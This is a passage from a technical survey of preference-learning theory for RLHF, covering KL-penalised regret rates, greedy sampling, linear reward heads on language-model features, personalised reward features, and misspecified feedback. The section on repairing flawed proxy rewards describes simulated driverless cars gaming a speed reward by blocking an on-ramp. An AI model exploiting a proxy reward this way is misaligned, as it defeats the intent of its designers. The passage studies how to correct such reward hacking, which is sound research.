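Pavlovic and colleagues replace the finite list of features with a kernel, which allows infinitely many. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and needs one comparison per round. For a common family of kernels, the Matérn kernels, its regret grows like T raised to the power

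1 − (b − 1)²/(2b(b + 1)),

where b is larger for smoother functions. The power approaches 1/2 for very smooth functions, but for b = 2 it is 0.92. A million rounds then give a bound of about 316,000, ignoring all other factors, and a hundred times as many rounds reduce the average loss per round by only about a third.

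## How a penalty for leaving a reference policy changes the rates

The √T regret bounds in the last four sections apply to a learner that maximises reward alone. If regret also counts the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, it can grow with the logarithm of T instead of the square root.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

Write π_ref for the reference policy, usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalised value of a policy π is

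J_τ(π) = E[ r(x, a) ] − τ · E[ KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ],

where a comes from π and τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) over answers from π. Most papers on this objective write 1/η for τ, but *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* writes η for τ itself.

To find the best policy, reweight the reference policy by exp(reward/τ):

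π_r(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) exp(r(x, a)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x, a) = τ log(π_r(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + τ log Z(x). If we substitute this into the objective, π_ref cancels and

J_τ(π) = E[ τ log Z(x) ] − τ · E[ KL(π ‖ π_r) ].

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only when π = π_r, so π_r is the unique optimum.

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 1 and 0. The optimal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time if τ = 1 and 99.995% of the time if τ = 0.1. Without a penalty, it would always give the better answer.

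### Why small errors cost so little

A learner with the estimate r̂ plays π_r̂, the policy that would be optimal if r̂ were correct. By the formula above, it loses exactly τ · KL(π_r̂ ‖ π_r), averaged over prompts.

Suppose again that two answers are equally likely, with τ = 1 and a true reward gap of 0. The optimal policy gives each answer half the time. If the estimated gap is 0.2, the learner gives one of them 55% of the time and loses about 0.005. If the estimated gap is 0.1, it loses about 0.00125, so halving the error divides the loss by four.

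In general, the loss for small errors is about

Var(r̂ − r)/(2τ),

where the variance is over the answers to a prompt, with an average over prompts. An error that shifts all rewards for a prompt equally has no variance and does no harm, which is convenient because comparisons cannot reveal such a shift. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove an upper bound of this form for errors of any size, with 1/τ in place of 1/(2τ) and the variance taken under a policy between the learned one and the optimum.

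Without a penalty, a small error can reverse a choice completely. If the true gap is 0.1 and the estimate is −0.1, the unpenalised learner always gives the worse answer and loses 0.1. With τ = 1, the penalised learner gives the worse answer only slightly too often and loses 0.005.

With the penalty, the loss in each round is at most proportional to the square of the score error, rather than to the error itself. After t rounds, the typical error in a score is about √(d/t). Over T rounds, these errors sum to about 2√(dT), but their squares sum to only about d log T. For an optimistic learner, the loss in round t is at most (4/τ)β²w_t², where w_t is the width of the action played and β is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the squared widths by order d log T. Since β² is also of order d log T, this argument bounds the regret by order d²(log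 T)²/τ, instead of d√T.

With d = 10, noise of standard deviation 1 and 100 million rounds, the new bound is about 250,000 for τ = 1, while the usual bound is 5 million. But the new bound is smaller only after about 84,000 rounds. For τ = 0.02, a penalty strength at which InstructGPT worked well, it is smaller only after about 800 million rounds.

### From 1/ε² to 1/ε

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) analysed the penalised objective for linear rewards and Bradley-Terry-Luce comparisons. Its online algorithm collects labels in batches. In each pair, one answer comes from the policy optimal for the current reward estimate, and the other comes from an "enhancer" policy, chosen to differ from the first policy in uncertain feature directions without moving too far from it. Without assuming coverage, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the penalised optimum from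 about κ²d²/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 260,000 comparisons.

The 1/ε² rate is the same as without a penalty because the proof bounds the reward errors under the optimal and learned policies separately. In the example with an estimated gap of 0.2, one reward may be 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low. Bounding the average error under each policy by 0.1 gives a total of 0.2, forty times the actual loss. These average errors mostly cancel because the two policies are nearly the same, but the proof does not use this.

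Tiapkin and co-authors had obtained a 1/ε rate in 2023 for learners that only explore, including in linear Markov decision processes. Zhao and colleagues proved the first such rate for penalised contextual bandits, in their 2024 paper. They assume that the true reward belongs to a known class of N functions with values between 0 and B. They also assume that the reference policy covers the class. For linear rewards, this means that ‖φ(x, a)‖²_(Σ⁻¹) ≤ D² for every possible answer, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ under the reference policy. D² is always at least d. Their algorithm has two stages:

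1. Collect m ratings of answers from the reference policy, fit the reward and compute the optimal policy for the estimate.
2. Collect n ratings of answers from this new policy, refit the reward to all the data and return the policy that is optimal for the new estimate.

Initial-stage and later-stage sample sizes m of order B²D² log(N)/τ² and n of order B² log(N)/(τε) suffice. Once every estimated reward is within τ of the truth, the new policy's probabilities are within a constant factor of those of the optimum and the final policy, so its answers provide the right data for the last fit. Poor coverage makes the initial stage longer but does not multiply the 1/ε term. For example, if d = D² = 10, B = 1, τ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and log N is about d, each stage needs 10,000 ratings, ignoring constants, and halving ε doubles only the later stage. If the feedback is comparisons, the link multiplies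 both m and n by e^B.

The same paper proves that some problems need at least order

min( log(N)/(τε), log(N)/ε² )

labels, for ε below 1/256 and τ below 1/4. The 1/ε rate therefore takes over only when ε is smaller than τ. A developer who uses τ = 0.02 and is content with a suboptimality of 0.05 gains nothing from it.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, remove the coverage assumption for numeric rewards. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, fits the reward by least squares, adds a bonus b for uncertainty and draws an action with probability proportional to π_ref · exp((r̂ + b)/τ). If the true reward lies in a class of N functions with values between 0 and 1, the regret is of order

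(1/τ) · log(NT/δ) · (sum of squared widths).

The earlier loss bound involves an unknown policy between the learned one and the optimum, and the learner has no data from that policy. When r̂ + b is optimistic, meaning it is at least the true reward for every action, the proof can replace that policy with the one the learner plays. The bound also extends to Markov decision processes, with an extra factor of H², if the class contains the true values and every one-step update of its value functions.

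For K separate actions, which need one feature each, the 2025 bound becomes K²(log T)²/τ. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to K(log T)²/τ and proves a lower bound of order (K/τ) log(τ²T/K). Because the learner draws its actions at random, a standard concentration inequality would add a term of order √T and cancel the improvement. The paper avoids this by applying a variance-sensitive inequality at several scales. Its analysis does not settle whether the bound for linear bandits with general features can also be reduced by a factor of d.

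Ji and colleagues also show that the speed-up ends when τ is below √(K/T), where the regret is of order √(KT) up to logarithms, as it is without a penalty. For 20 articles and 10,000 visits, this threshold is about 0.045. In their simulations with four actions and a million rounds, the worst regret grew like √T without a penalty. With a penalty, its growth slowed over time, and stronger penalties slowed it more.

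### Greedy sampling

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, from October 2025, proves that an online learner does not need optimism. In each round, the learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood, draws one answer from the policy that is optimal for that estimate and another from the reference policy, and receives a comparison of the two. "Greedy" means that the learner adds no bonus to the estimated reward, though the policy is still random.

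That randomness provides the exploration. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal satisfies

e^(−1/τ) ≤ π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ≤ e^(1/τ).

The learner therefore never stops trying an answer that the reference policy can give, as an unpenalised greedy learner might.

The theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to the class but does not assume coverage. It gives logarithmic regret multiplied by e^(1/τ). Ji and colleagues list the full factor as e^(2/τ)/τ, which is about 7 for τ = 1 and about 5 billion for τ = 0.1. In the optimistic bound, the factor is only 1/τ.

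The paper also covers a fixed dataset, where the learner fits the reward once and returns the corresponding policy. Let C be the largest ratio between the probability of a pair of answers under the reference policy and its probability in the data. The suboptimality is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of comparisons is at least

6 e^(2/τ + 1) · C · log(N/δ)/(τε).

With 1,100 candidate reward functions, δ = 0.05, C = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 120,000 comparisons when τ = 1 and 80 trillion when τ = 0.1.

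The paper leaves open whether the exponential factors are necessary. An example suggests that the online learner cannot always avoid one. Let τ = 0.1, and suppose that the reference policy gives an answer worth 1 only once in 22,000 draws and otherwise gives one worth 0. The optimal policy gives the good answer half the time. If the fitted reward of an untried answer is 0, the greedy learner keeps playing the reference policy. With two draws per round, it takes about 11,000 rounds to see the good answer, and in each of those rounds its penalised reward is 0.07 below the optimum. An optimistic learner would try the good answer often once it learned that the common answer was worth little. Shared features can also help the greedy learner if other answers reveal the value of the rare one.

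*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that a pessimistic learner with fixed data achieves the 1/ε rate when the data cover the optimal policy. The number of labels it needs is proportional to the ratio between that policy's probabilities and those in the data, and a lower bound shows that this dependence is necessary. If the data come from the reference policy, the ratio can approach e^(1/τ).

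The table compares the guarantees, ignoring constants and most logarithms. The regret bounds assume linear features, where log N is of order d.

| Result | Feedback | Coverage assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* | comparisons | none | κ²d²/ε² labels |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | ratings | reference policy covers all directions | B²(D²/τ² + 1/(τε)) log N labels |
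| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | comparisons | the same, for reward differences | e^B(D²/τ² + 1/(τε)) log N labels |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | ratings | none | regret d²(log T)²/τ |
| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, online | comparisons | none | regret e^(2/τ) d²(log T)²/τ |
| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, fixed data | comparisons | data cover the reference policy | e^(2/τ) C log(N)/(τε) labels |

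In simulations with linear rewards and six actions, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than two versions with a bonus, but its regret grew at a similar rate. All runs used τ = 1, where the exponential factor is small, so they do not test how greedy sampling behaves under a weak penalty.

For numeric rewards, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves a regret bound that is a power of log T and does not explicitly contain the eluder dimension (here, the sum of squared widths). Other penalties can also give fast rates. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the 1/ε rate with the two policies swapped in the divergence. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends logarithmic-type regret to any strongly convex penalty,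 in a model that allows cyclic preferences.

### What the fast rates do not say

All these guarantees compare the learner with the penalised optimum, which may earn much less reward than the best policy. Suppose there are two answers with rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each half the time, and τ = 1. The penalised optimum then gives the worse answer 27% of the time. A learner that followed this policy for 10,000 rounds would have no penalised regret but earn about 2,700 less reward than one that always gave the better answer. Ji and colleagues warn that logarithmic regret under the penalised objective may not mean optimal regret in the ordinary sense.

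The difference is at most τ log(1/p) per round if the reference policy gives the best answer to every prompt with probability at least p. For p = 1 in a million and τ = 0.02, that is 0.28. An optimistic learner's ordinary regret is therefore at most of order

τT log(1/p) + d²(log T)²/τ.

Weakening the penalty shrinks the left-hand term and increases the other. The best balance is at τ of about d log(T)/√T, where the total is of order d√T up to logarithms, so the penalty does not make the original problem any easier. The greedy bound gives a worse tradeoff because its factor e^(2/τ) exceeds T once τ falls below 2/log T. When τ is near 2/log T, the left-hand term is of order T/log T, barely below the trivial limit.

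The regret of greedy sampling also leaves out the reference policy's answer in each comparison. That is reasonable if paid labellers read both answers and only the learned policy will serve users. If the comparisons take place in a live chatbot, half of the answers users see come from the reference policy and never improve. Regret that counts both answers, as in dueling bandits, then grows in proportion to T whenever the reference policy is worse than the best one.

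## Linear reward models on neural network features

Every guarantee so far takes the feature map φ as given. In early robotics work, engineers wrote it by hand. In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had people compare pairs of simulated driving trajectories, and fitted the weights of a linear reward to their choices. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) explains that the comparisons in such a driving study determine the relative importance of avoiding collisions and keeping speed.

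A linear reward model is limited by its list of features. If a passenger dislikes sharp braking and no feature measures it, no choice of weights can express the dislike. The 2021 paper therefore also learns extra nonlinear features from the comparisons. Linear rewards are still used in robotics. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for example, uses one whose features may come from an engineer, a trained network or a language model given a description of the task.

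Nobody can list the features that determine the quality of an answer to an arbitrary prompt, so language model developers take the features from the neural network itself.

### The reward head

A language model represents a text as vectors called hidden states, one per token in each layer. To build a reward model, developers usually remove the part that predicts the next token and put a reward head in its place, a vector w with one weight for each entry of the hidden state. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, gives the calculation as

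r(x, a) = ⟨w, LN(h)⟩ + b,

where h is the last layer's hidden state at the final token, LN is a normalisation step, and b is a constant that cancels in comparisons. LN(h) is φ(x, a), and w plays the part of θ. Apart from a learned rescaling, normalisation gives the entries a mean square of 1, so a vector of 4,096 entries has length 64. Dividing the features by 64 and multiplying the weights by 64 restores the convention that features have length at most 1, and changes no score.

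Some heads have several rows. The head of ArmoRM, a publicly released reward model, has 19 rows, and each gives a linear score for a different attribute of the answer.

### Which cases the theory covers

The formula is always linear in w. Whether the earlier guarantees apply depends on what else changes during training.

| Case | What the developer fits | Fitting problem | Do the guarantees apply? |
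|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | the weights | convex | yes, if the reward is linear in the features |
| Jointly trained features | the weights and the network | non-convex | no |
| Shared learned features | the network on many people's labels, then one new person's weights | non-convex, then convex | only to the new person's weights |

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) assumes frozen features, on the grounds that many modern reward models are linear layers on top of pretrained language models. But developers usually train the network too. For example, *CRISP* (2026) adds a randomly initialised linear head to each of two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and fine-tunes all the weights on comparisons for two epochs.

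Joint training violates two assumptions of the theory, that the loss is convex and that the features do not depend on the labels. A confidence ellipsoid built from the final features is too small because it does not account for how different labels would have changed those features. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies joint training with a single-index model, in which the reward is a nonlinear function of one weighted sum of the inputs.

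Freezing the network after training does not fully solve the problem. If a developer refits the head to the same comparisons used to train the network, the features of those pairs already reflect the noise in their labels. Using new comparisons avoids this. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) freezes the language model part of its reward model during reinforcement learning and updates only the head, mainly to reduce computation. It also cites evidence that retraining just the last layer on a small dataset can make a network more robust.

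### What dimension costs

If the error in the estimated score gaps is about √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 100d comparisons. That is 600 comparisons for six features, about 410,000 for the 4,096 entries of LLaMA 7B's hidden state, and 1.2 million for the 12,288 entries of GPT-3's. These figures omit constants, including a factor of at least four from the Fisher information.

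Features taken from a network usually vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the problem easier. Let s₁, …, s_d be the eigenvalues of Σ, which measure how much the observed feature differences vary along each axis. For a ridge penalty λ, the effective dimension is

d_eff(λ) = Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ).

In d_eff, a direction with variance far above λ counts as almost 1, and one with variance far below λ counts as almost 0. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses d_eff in place of d in one of its guarantees. It also notes that d_eff is at most the number of directions in which the features vary, and at most the total variance divided by λ.

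Suppose that d is 4,096, the total variance is 1, and the variance along the i-th axis is proportional to 1/i². With λ = 0.001 the effective dimension is 38, so the learner needs about 3,800 comparisons instead of the 410,000. The penalty adds a bias of λB² to the squared error. For B = 1 this bias is 0.001, a tenth of the target of 0.01. For B = 5 it would be 0.025, so the learner has to lower λ to 0.00004 to keep the bias at 0.001, which raises the effective dimension to about 190.

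There is some evidence that a few directions carry much of the useful information. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, averaged the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B over each of its solutions to mathematics problems and compressed the averages to 50 dimensions. A linear classifier could then tell correct solutions from incorrect ones about 80% of the time, whichever layer the states came from. The model gets about 47% of such problems right, so guessing would succeed about half the time.

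A low effective dimension helps only with pairs like those in the data. In the example with λ = 0.001, an error of 0.1 in the data-weighted norm still allows an error of about 3 in the score along a direction of length 1 that the data hardly cover. The bound B = 1 already prevents any two parameters from differing by more than 2 along that direction, so the data give essentially no information about it. Best-of-N sampling generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes its failures in the same terms, with the true reward depending only on certain feature directions and the learned reward going wrong in the directions perpendicular to them.

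### Frozen features against fully trained reward models

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, come close to a direct comparison. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters as ordinary reward models on 95,017 comparisons, using LoRA, a method that adjusts a network through small added matrices. Then they froze each network and fitted five linear probes to its features. Each probe passes a weighted sum of the features through a logistic curve to give a score from 1 to 5 for one quality, such as accuracy or clarity, and the reward is the average of the five scores. They trained the probes on scores from two stronger language models, which rated both answers in 9,400 pairs. The table gives the mean over four benchmarks and both model sizes.

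| Network | Head | Labels for the head | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-trained | one linear score, trained with the network | comparisons | 61.9% |
| original, frozen | five linear probes | scores from two language models | 65.3% |
| LoRA-trained, then frozen | five linear probes | scores from two language models | 67.0% |

The bottom two rows differ only in the features, so adapting the network to preferences added 1.7 points. The probes also learned from the judgements of stronger models, so the top two rows do not show that frozen features beat trained ones. Splitting the reward into five qualities made little difference, since a single probe for the average score reached 66.4%.

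The probes combine hidden states from six layers, so each has 30,720 or 49,152 weights, more than the 18,800 answers they were trained on. Many weight vectors would fit those answers about equally well. Wang and colleagues start from zero weights, penalise large ones and stop when the error on separate validation data no longer falls. Using only the last layer cuts the number of weights to a sixth and lowers the score by half a point.

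Guo and colleagues read the reward from the hidden states of the same model that wrote the answer. Their method, SWIFT, has about 270,000 parameters. It computes a linear reward for every token and averages these rewards, giving more weight to tokens that a second linear function marks as important. They trained it on 6,000 questions with eight solutions each, labelled by whether the final answer was correct. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote 64 solutions to each problem in the MATH dataset, SWIFT's choice was correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the best of six full-sized reward models and 50.2% for a seven-billion-parameter model that Guo and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same kind of data.

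On the easier GSM8K problems, the fine-tuned model was slightly ahead, with 91.0% against 90.6%. SWIFT also has an advantage unrelated to linearity, because it uses the internal states of the model that produced the text, while the other reward models use only the text. Correctness may also be easier to predict from those states than human preference is.

A frozen network does not guarantee good features. *OR Else* (2026) trained a small nonlinear head on a compressed, frozen one-billion-parameter Llama model with 8,000 comparisons, and the head correctly predicted only 60–61% of those same comparisons. The small network or the short training, three passes over the data, may explain this. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that a linear head on frozen vision-language features can make a strong reward model, but that higher accuracy on preference benchmarks need not lead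 to better best-of-N choices. Retraining the head on checked outputs from the model it would score improved its choice of captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

### Choosing comparisons by last-layer information

The theory of experimental design assumes fixed features, but a developer can still apply it to whatever the last layer currently computes. Shen and colleagues tested this with a small network of three hidden layers on top of fixed embeddings of prompts and answers. The last hidden layer supplies φ, and the final linear layer supplies the weights. Each round has four steps:

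1. Draw 500 prompts and form 20,000 candidate pairs from their answers.
2. Add up the Fisher information of all the candidates, using the current model's predicted probabilities p, to get a matrix I.
3. Score each pair by p(1 − p)‖ψ‖²_(I⁻¹), and label the pairs with the highest scores.
4. Retrain the whole small network, including the layers that produce φ.

A pair's score in step 3 is proportional to the rate at which det I grows as that pair gets more weight. Scoring pairs individually avoids an intractable search for the best subset, but it ignores overlap. If one pair scores highly, a nearly identical pair does too, even if labelling one of them would be enough.

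Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on answers from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured how well each reward model ranked 500 answers to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was. The D-optimal rule and a variant that also counts the information in earlier labels did best and were the most stable across five repetitions. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes or the largest predicted reward gaps was less reliable. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining helped the D-optimal rules, and allowing comparisons between answers to different prompts helped every method.

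Published reward models supplied all the labels, so the experiments test how quickly a design recovers a known reward, not how well it handles inconsistent human judgements. Retraining changes φ after every batch, so pairs that were optimal for the old features may not be optimal for the new ones. Shen and colleagues conjecture that the method works because the reward is already close to linear in the embeddings.

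### A few features shared between people

Fitting 4,096 weights to one person's taste would take more comparisons than anyone will make. An alternative is to learn a few features from many people and then fit only the new person's weights. The reward of person h is

r_h(x, a) = ⟨θ_h, φ(x, a)⟩,

where φ is a network with a small number d of outputs that everyone shares. Three groups proposed this model at about the same time, among them Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*.

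Learning φ is the hard part, because the likelihood contains the product of unknown weights and unknown features. For any invertible matrix R, replacing φ with Rφ and every θ_h with (R⁻¹)ᵀθ_h leaves all scores unchanged, so the data can't determine the features' axes or scale. Shenfeld and colleagues start training from a singular value decomposition of the table of users' answers, which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation. They also penalise long weight vectors. When they left out either step, results varied more between training runs. Once φ is fixed, ordinary logistic regression can estimate a new person's weights.

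Barreto and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on 60,829 comparisons labelled by simulated raters. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model was not given these properties and learned its own features. With 32 learned features and ten comparisons from each of 500 new simulated users, it predicted about 70% of their other choices.

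Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same ten comparisons worked no better than leaving the model unadapted. That model had been trained on data from all the raters without rater identities, and its features had apparently lost the distinctions on which people disagreed. A linear head on frozen features can therefore fail at one task even when the features work well for another.

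The √(d/n) rule gives an error of about 1.8 for 32 weights and ten comparisons, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The task was easier than the rule suggests, because the simulated users never made mistakes and the model only had to predict which answer won, not by how much. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as the users and kept only examples on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. With 50 comparisons from the new user, the shared features matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

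Barreto and colleagues also analyse how many raters the training data need. For a given model and a large number m of raters with n comparisons each, the training loss differs from the true loss by at most about

√( 2 log(2/δ) · (v/n + u)/m ),

where v is the average variance of the loss within one person's comparisons and u is the variance between people. More comparisons per person reduce only the first part. If u = v, asking 100 people 100 questions each gives a bound seven times as wide as asking 10,000 people one question each. The method of Shenfeld and colleagues pulls the other way, since it needs several people to judge the same pair. Few datasets have such overlap, so they used language models to play most of their users.

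In their tests on PRISM with 40 answers per user, using more than six features improved predictions little. They choose each question to maximise ‖ψ‖_(H⁻¹), where H is the Fisher information accumulated so far plus the ridge penalty. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Twenty-eight volunteers also took part, each making 15 comparisons to fit the weights and 15 more as a test. They preferred the personalised version of a GPT-4o answer to the original 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The features came entirely from simulated users, which makes the result more impressive. But every test compared a rewritten answer with an original, so the result does not separate the effect of personal weights from that of rewriting in general.

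*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises such methods for fitting each new user separately, without using other users' weights to learn which tastes are common. It also criticises them for representing each user by a single estimate with no measure of its uncertainty.

### Repairing a flawed proxy reward

Comparisons also have less to teach if the learner starts from a reward that someone has written down. Such a proxy is often nearly right but has a loophole. In a traffic simulation, for example, rewarding high average speed led driverless cars to block a motorway on-ramp, so that slower traffic could not merge. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the proxy and learn a correction g, so that the repaired reward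 is r̂ = r_proxy + g. Each round of their method, PBRR, has three steps:

1. Find the policy that is best for the current repaired reward.
2. Ask for comparisons between its trajectories and those of a reference policy, which need not be good.
3. Refit g to all the comparisons so far.

The loss in step 3 is the usual Bradley-Terry-Luce loss plus two penalties. The first applies to pairs the proxy ranked correctly and keeps g close to zero on both trajectories. The second applies to pairs the proxy ranked wrongly and keeps g close to zero on the preferred trajectory only. Suppose the proxy gives A a total of 10 and B a total of 6, but the person prefers B. Raising B or lowering A would fix the order, and the second penalty favours lowering A, on the assumption that most loopholes come from rewarding bad behaviour too much. Both penalties shrink over the rounds in case that assumption is wrong.

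The regret theorem assumes that a trajectory's total reward is linear in known features. It covers a version of PBRR that checks whether comparing the two policies is informative enough. If either policy is clearly not optimal, or if their expected features differ in directions that the data already cover well, the learner runs the most uncertain pair of plausible policies instead, as in LPbRL. A constant C₁ ≥ 1 sets how far the usual pair may fall short of the most uncertain one. With known transitions the regret is of order

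C₁(κ + LB)d√T,

which is C₁ times the bound for LPbRL. The quality of the proxy does not appear, so the theorem shows that repair does little harm in the worst case, not that a good proxy saves comparisons.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the theorem on three random decision processes with six states, three actions and four steps, small enough to check all 729 deterministic policies that choose actions based only on the state. The true reward was linear in 18 features, one for each state-action pair. They built each proxy reward by adding a bonus to three pairs, so that its best policy ranked between the 12th and 19th percentiles of true reward. Over 50,000 rounds and 20 repetitions, regret grew more slowly than √T in the second half of the run for C₁ = 1, 2 and 5.

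For these problems κ is about 405, and the bound with C₁ = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, is about 1.7 million, although no learner could lose more than 600,000. The theorem's confidence width was also too large to rule out any policy, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a much smaller one, tuned on separate runs to keep the best policy among the candidates at least 99% of the time. The experiment supports the predicted growth rate but not the theorem's constants.

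Their main experiments drop the check and use a neural network for g, so the regret theorem does not cover them. In simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world, all with simulated preferences, PBRR did at least as well as methods that learned a reward from scratch or repaired the proxy in other ways. In every task except traffic, it was significantly better than each of them in at least one round. But the proxy has to contain some information. When a randomly initialised network replaced the proxy in the grid world, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest learning the reward from scratch in such cases.

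## When the model of feedback is wrong

Real feedback rarely satisfies all the assumptions that the guarantees so far share. Depending on which assumption fails and how, the effect ranges from none to a constant loss in every round.

### Rewards that are only nearly linear

Suppose the best linear fit misses the true reward of each action by at most ε, so that r(a) = ⟨θ, φ(a)⟩ + Δₐ with |Δₐ| ≤ ε. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, show that finding an action within about ε of the best can require trying almost every action. With few trials, the best general guarantee is an action within order ε√d of the best.

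The barrier arises because the number of vectors that can be nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the dimension d, although only d can be exactly perpendicular. If d is at least 8 log(k)/ε², there are k feature vectors of length 1 whose inner products with one another are at most ε in size. If θ equals the feature vector of one action, that action scores 1 and every other action scores between −ε and ε. A problem in which that action is worth 1 and all the others are worth exactly 0 is therefore within ε of linear. The same holds whichever of the k actions is worth 1. A learner that tries a wrong action sees a 0, which rules out only that action, so it needs about k/2 trials on average even without noise. For ε = 0.2 and a million actions, 2,764 features are enough to create this problem, fewer than LLaMA 7B's hidden state has.

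The factor √d also appears in the positive result, because errors at the tried actions can add up. Suppose the learner tries d actions whose features are the coordinate axes, and each reward is ε higher than the linear model predicts. Every estimated weight is then too high by ε. For an action with features (1/√d, …, 1/√d), the estimated score is too high by d · ε/√d = ε√d. Lattimore and colleagues prove that a near-optimal experimental design keeps the error to this order for every action. With about 4d log log d + 16 trials, the learner finds an action within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the learner needs 50 trials and the shortfall is at most 0.11. For d = 4,096 and the same ε, the bound on the shortfall is 1.83, which is almost no guarantee if rewards lie between −1 and 1.

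With noisy ratings and k actions, their elimination algorithm has regret of order

√(dT log(kT)) + ε√d · T log T.

Ignoring logarithms, the two terms are equal after 10,000 rounds for d = 10 and ε = 0.01. After that the second term dominates, and the bound allows a loss of about 0.03 in every round however long the learner continues. Only better features can remove this loss, and planning can magnify it. In a Markov decision process where a reward t steps ahead is discounted by a factor of γᵗ, their method's shortfall is of order ε√d/(1 − γ)², which for γ = 0.9 is a hundred times ε√d.

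### An unknown link

Maximum likelihood requires the link function. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Single Index Bandits*, ran two standard algorithms on rewards generated by one increasing curve while the algorithms assumed another. Over 10,000 rounds, both did much worse than when they assumed the right curve. In the single-index bandit, which Kang and colleagues introduce, the reward is

y = f(⟨θ*, φ⟩) + ε,

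where ε is again noise and the learner knows neither θ* nor the curve f.

If f is increasing, the action with the highest score is still the best, so the learner only needs the direction of θ*. Stein's identity supplies it. Let p be the probability density of the feature vectors and let S(φ) = −∇log p(φ). Integration by parts gives

E[y S(φ)] = E[f′(⟨θ*, φ⟩)] θ*.

The left-hand side is an average that the learner can estimate from data, and the right-hand side points along θ* for any curve with a positive average slope. If the features are standard normal, S(φ) = φ, and the estimate is the average of reward times feature vector. Kang and colleagues also cap extreme values and prove that the error is of order √(d/n), the same as for linear regression.

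This method needs strong assumptions about the features. The learner must know p, and the actions on offer must be fresh independent draws from p in every round. The average slope must not be zero, which rules out f(z) = z² with features symmetric around zero. Nobody can write down p for features from a neural network, but Dey, Bhore and Ghosh (2026) suggest estimating it from logged data (*Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits*).

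ESTOR, the main algorithm of Kang and colleagues, works in epochs of increasing length and plays greedily in each one according to the estimate from the previous epoch. Greedy play changes the distribution of the observed features, but the learner can calculate the new distribution. The played action has the highest estimated score among K independent draws, so its density is K·p(φ)·F(⟨θ̂, φ⟩)^(K−1), where p is the density of a single draw and F is the cumulative distribution function of its estimated score. The learner uses this density for the next estimate. It needs no exploration bonus because the randomly drawn actions provide enough variety.

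If f can rise and fall, the action with the highest score may not be the best, so the learner has to learn the curve as well as the direction. The algorithm of Dey and colleagues first estimates the direction from random actions. It then divides the range of scores into about T^(1/3) bins and treats each bin as one action in an ordinary bandit. Bins of width w add up to about Tw to the regret because they group unequal rewards, and exploring them adds about √(T/w). The two terms are equal at w = T^(−1/3), where both are T^(2/3). Dey and colleagues prove that this growth in T is unavoidable, because the curve could have a small bump in any of the bins.

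The table gives the bounds for d = 10, 20 actions per round and 100 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Curve | Algorithm | Order of regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
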